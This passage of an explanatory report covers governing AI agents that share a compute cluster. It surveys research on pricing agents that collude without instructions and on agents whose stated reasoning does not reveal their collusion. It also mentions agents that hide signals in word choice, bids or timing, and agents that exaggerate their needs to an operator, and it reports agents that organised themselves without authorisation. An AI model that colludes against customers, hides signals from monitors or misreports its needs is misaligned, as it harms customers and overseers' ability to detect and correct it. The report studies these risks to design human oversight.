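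The owners can test for this by sending their agents false notices of both kinds. An agent fails if its requests change before it has checked the scheduler's own figure. As with the king's announcements, the safest fix is to have the agents' code accept supply figures only from signed meter readings, so the language model can't act on any others.

### Conditions that make an arrangement more stable

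The table rates the evidence for five conditions. Most of that evidence comes from simulations, so even a strong rating doesn't guarantee the same result on a real cluster.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | In Borah's simulation, 52 of 55 runs lasted among equals and 15 of 55 with a king. Human kings also reduced their groups' earnings. | Moderate. Both experiments support a limit on the strongest member, but neither allowed talk or penalties. |
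| Stable membership | One unsuitable newcomer harmed cooperative groups in two simulations. | Moderate for newcomers and weak for upgrades, where the evidence compares separate groups. |
| Slack | Agents drained an electricity reserve only when they needed more than it could replace, and fisheries rarely survived a tight supply. | Strong in simulations, with similar results from several models and two resources. |
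| Quick detection | If detection takes five days instead of one, the discount factor that A needs rises from 0.27 to 0.77. | Strong in theory, but it rests on calculation. |
| Diverse models | Copies of one model crowd onto the same server and share mistakes. Different models can also share mistakes or follow clashing rules. | Mixed. Diversity helps against identical choices but can make it harder to agree on conventions. |

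## Deciding what people must still control

Agents that share a cluster without conflict can still harm people outside their agreement. Suppose A and B both use their hours on the cluster to sell the same translation service. A batch costs 2 credits to produce, and customers buy ten batches a day from whichever agent is cheaper, at any price up to 6 credits. If the agents compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 2. If both charge 6, each sells five batches a day and makes a profit of 20 credits.

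They need no contract to keep the price there. If A charges 5, it sells all ten batches and earns 30 credits that day, but if B then drops its price to 2 for good, A earns nothing afterwards. A does at least as well by charging 6 if

20/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 30, or *δ* ≥ 1/3.

This is the same kind of threat that keeps A to its 60 GPU-hours. But the agreement on the cluster raises useful work from 30 hours a day to 100, while the high price only moves 40 credits a day from the customers to the agents.

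### How pricing programs came to hold prices up

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit of each possible price and corrects the estimates as results come in. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. Similar effects may already exist outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software.

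Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning requires. Fish and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on them reached above-competitive prices without being told to collude, and that harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms selling several goods divided the markets among themselves, again without communicating. When agents can talk, they may collude openly. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Their only stated goal was to maximise profit, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they were also told to obey competition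 law.

The way an owner connects a model to the market matters too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, as in the example of A and B. They first paired seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible ways. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had settled near the competitive price. They then tested language models in two main arrangements:

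- An agent that saw the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and set one price every round kept prices high when it played against a copy of itself.
- An agent that saw a summary of past results, and only every 25 rounds chose how likely it was to charge each price, moved towards the competitive price against a copy.

An auditor who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Mixing different agents doesn't reliably protect customers either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the translation example, a single agent with a discount factor below one third would end the collusion. But when Bichler and colleagues combined different arrangements, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it, and both prices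 stayed above cost.

### Telling coordination from collusion

When agents divide a cluster's hours, each stays out of the other's part, which is useful there but usually harms customers when agents divide a market the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* makes a similar point that when agents learn to coordinate on shared tasks, the same ability could resemble collusion in a competitive market.

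One way to tell coordination from collusion is to add up the gains and losses of everyone affected, including customers, the cluster's operator and anyone waiting to join. If the agents gain only what outsiders lose, they are colluding. For example, if A and B both exaggerate their needs so that the operator buys more machines, the operator can detect this by comparing the hours they request with the jobs they complete.

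Prices are harder to judge, because high prices may reflect high costs. An investigator can run the agents in a test market with known costs and make one of them cut its price for a single round. Retaliation alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competitors also match price cuts. But if both agents then return to a price well above cost, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did, the threat of retaliation is probably keeping the price high.

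Reading the agents' stated reasoning is a weaker test. In an invented example by Reid and colleagues, records of this reasoning show that several sales agents have each concluded that undercutting is unprofitable. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasoning and behaviour of nine models and found no dependable link between the two. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately reflected its intention to cooperate, but the model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. A record that mentions collusion is useful evidence, but an agent may still be colluding even if its record doesn't mention it.

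Owners also have little reason to look for collusion, since it earns them money. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared framework require monitoring of every participant and checks for matching price changes across the whole market. This would also help against agents that hide signals in their word choice, bids or timing.

### Three positions on who should decide

#### The agents should settle matters themselves

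Suppose the agents on a large cluster produce 2,000 contested decisions a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time reviewers. A smaller staff would delay every job or approve decisions without reading them, and an owner who relied on those approvals would be worse off than one who knew nobody was checking. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) adds that automatic rulings and enforcement avoid delay and treat similar cases alike. People make mistakes too, so sending a case to a person helps only if that person is right more often than the AI adjudicator.

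This argument is convincing for a dispute over eight credits that affects only A and B. It fails when both agents benefit from the same wrong, because neither will complain. No adjudicator would hear about the translation price of six credits unless customers could bring a case. Owners also cannot assume that agents will cooperate only in approved ways. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, large groups of OpenAI agents organised themselves without authorisation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

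#### People should write code that binds the agents

Fixed code decides as quickly as the agents do, and nobody can flatter or mislead it with a well-written argument. Owners can read the rules before they join, and if a rule turns out badly, they know who wrote it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) recommends this kind of check where a short record can prove compliance, as with limits on what an agent may spend or authorise. It favours broader review for decisions that require judgment, if the reviewers are good at making them.

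Code can't decide what its programmers never defined, and it keeps applying a rule after the reason for the rule has gone, as the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues showed.

#### People should keep the final appeal and the power to stop

A person can ask whether a rule makes sense, as well as whether an agent followed it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, for example, describes an invented case in which an agent withholds a payment of €340,000 because it has found a critical news report from 2023 about the recipient. The agent's rules require it to stop any payment if such a report is less than 36 months old, even if the recipient has since fixed the problem.

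The recipient's lawyers complain, and a panel of three people has 72 hours to decide. On the second day, the panel gets the complete record of the agent's searches and reasoning. On the third, it votes 3–0 to release the payment and recommends an exception for problems that the recipient has fixed. The company then reviews the amendment for 48 hours. Software checks it for conflicts with other rules, and a human board approves it.

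The case comes from the foundation that develops the platform, so it illustrates a procedure but doesn't test it. The panel's composition is also questionable. One member works for the company whose agent stopped the payment, the platform appoints another, and the third is a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator, while the recipient chooses none of them.

A 72-hour wait is acceptable for a payment but not for access to the cluster. If A's complaint got B suspended for that long, B would lose 120 GPU-hours before anyone heard its side. B should keep its share during an appeal unless its jobs are damaging the machines.

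In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, fixed code sends any action it rejects to a queue for human review. A reviewer can approve, reject or change the action. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the rejection stands. Treating silence as refusal is safe for a purchase, but it would be dangerous if the agent were asking to shut down an overheating machine.

*AgentCity* (2026) describes code that accepts approvals and rejections of certain work only from the registered address of a human override panel. This prevents agents from approving the work themselves, but the owners would need a backup in case the panel lost access to that address.

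A human order must also reach the agent in time. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then halves the limit during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The agent could check the limit again just before it commits, and the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period.

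The table compares the three positions on four tests.

| | Agents decide | Code written by people decides | People decide appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Seconds or minutes | Almost immediate | From 30 minutes to three days in these designs |
| **Accountability** | Weak, because owners answer for decisions that nobody reviewed | Clear, if the rule's authors are on record | Clear, if a named person makes each decision |
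| **Errors** | Copies of one model repeat the same mistake | The same wrong result recurs until somebody changes the code | People can catch a bad rule, but not if they are rushed |
| **Human influence over time** | Lowest from the start | Lasts while people understand and revise the code | Fades if approval becomes routine |

Each position is strongest for a different kind of decision, so the owners can combine them. Code can enforce quotas and spending limits, an AI adjudicator can handle small disputes about what the rules mean, and people can hear serious appeals and approve changes to the most important rules. People also need to be able to stop the agents without the agents' cooperation.

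### Who is liable for an agent's agreement

Two programs can make a binding contract under existing American law. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Under these laws, A's owner couldn't escape the 60/40 split just because nobody at the firm had read it.

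Courts have also held companies responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a contract between trading programs. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's program sold a digital currency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake. A program has no beliefs about mistakes, so the court examined what its programmer had known and held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

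The court's reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. An arbiter made of fixed code fits that description. A language model may offer terms that its owner never foresaw, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine. The owners can reduce this uncertainty if their agreement names a legally responsible person or company for every agent and states which commitments an agent has no authority to make.

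Two gaps remain. Reid and colleagues note that the law currently directs claims to a principal, which doesn't help if an agent has outlived its owner or never had one. The second gap concerns collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American law against price-fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claim under it must show some form of agreement. If A and B each learn separately that undercutting doesn't pay, customers may have no agreement to point to. Bichler and colleagues avoid using the word "collusion" to describe their own results because it has a specific legal meaning.

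### How people could gradually lose control

People can lose influence without any agent breaking a rule. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over more of both. They quote an earlier argument by Critch and Russell that companies will hand control to AI to complete deals faster, and will prefer to deal with other fully automated companies.

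The same thing could happen on the cluster. Suppose a person at B's firm must approve every trade of spare hours, and approval takes two hours. A needs extra hours within ten minutes, so it trades with C, whose agent can agree at once. B's owner loses business and stops requiring approval. Each owner's decision is sensible for that owner, but soon no person sees any of the trades. If the agents then start to keep newcomers out or raise prices for customers, nobody is in a position to notice.

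*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The owners have reason to take precautions even if they reject that assumption, because one faster competitor is enough to put pressure on B.

If the shared agreement makes human review compulsory for everyone, no owner gains by dropping it. The review can follow routine trades so that it doesn't slow them down. The owners should also agree to the review early. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for 64 governance functions in OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents, and found at most 19% of them, though this figure is a rough guide because the list of functions comes from a single sociological theory. Ruan argues that institutions are easier to build before the agents' habits become fixed.

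Reviewers may approve rulings without reading the cases, even when a rule requires review. The owners can test for this, as they can with the agents' votes, by adding a few rulings they know to be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that putting somebody's name on an escalation list doesn't preserve their skills, so the owners should also practise stopping the agents and running the cluster by hand.

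### Which disputes should go to a person

The owners can sort disputes with four questions, asked in this order:

1. **Is the harm reversible?** If neither a later ruling nor a payment could repair it, the scheduler holds the action until a named person decides. For each type of action, the owners choose in advance what happens if that person doesn't answer.
2. **Could an outsider lose?** If so, the case goes to a person who works for none of the agents' owners, however small the sum. Outsiders must also be able to file complaints themselves.
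3. **Is the possible loss large?** Cases above an agreed limit go to a person. Related disputes count together, since a loss of eight credits a day adds up to 2,920 in a year.
4. **Is the adjudicator unsure?** *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, sends a case to human reviewers if its AI judges disagree, if their confidence is low, or if the facts are clear but don't show whether the agent's conduct was justified. The owners can use the same signals for any dispute worth more than the cost of a review.

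Code or an AI adjudicator handles everything else. The agents shouldn't be the only ones who can request human review. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a review can also start when the rules require one for a certain action, or when the software coordinating the agents detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

To set the limit in the third question, let *q* be the share of such cases that the adjudicator gets wrong, *r* the share that a person gets wrong, and *c* the cost of a review. Sending a case with a possible loss of *L* to a person is worthwhile if

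*L* × (*q* − *r*) > *c*.

If the adjudicator is wrong in 10% of cases, a person is wrong in 4%, and a review costs 15 credits, the limit is 250 credits. The owners can estimate both error rates from the test cases they use to choose an adjudicator. Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the adjudicator's, or they may simply agree with it.

| Dispute | Reversible? | Possible loss | Outsiders affected? | Who decides |
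|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents want the last eight GPUs for an hour | Yes, by payment | 8 credits | No | Code |
| A says that a crashed job doesn't count as use | Yes, by payment | 8 credits | No | AI adjudicator |
| B faces a fine of 300 credits | Yes, by refund | 300 credits | No | A person |
| A wants to delete B's only copy of a trained model to free storage | No | Unknown | Possibly | A person, before the deletion |
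| A and B want to set a joint minimum price | Partly | None for A or B | Yes, customers | An independent person |

The owners then need to check the workload. If 1% of 2,000 daily disputes go to a person and each takes half an hour, the reviews take ten hours a day, which is too much for one person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points out that a percentage means little without the expected number of cases. If there are too many cases, the owners can hire another reviewer or raise the limit of 250 credits. They shouldn't save time by skipping human review of cases that involve irreversible harm or outsiders, because a later payment between A and B can't put those right.
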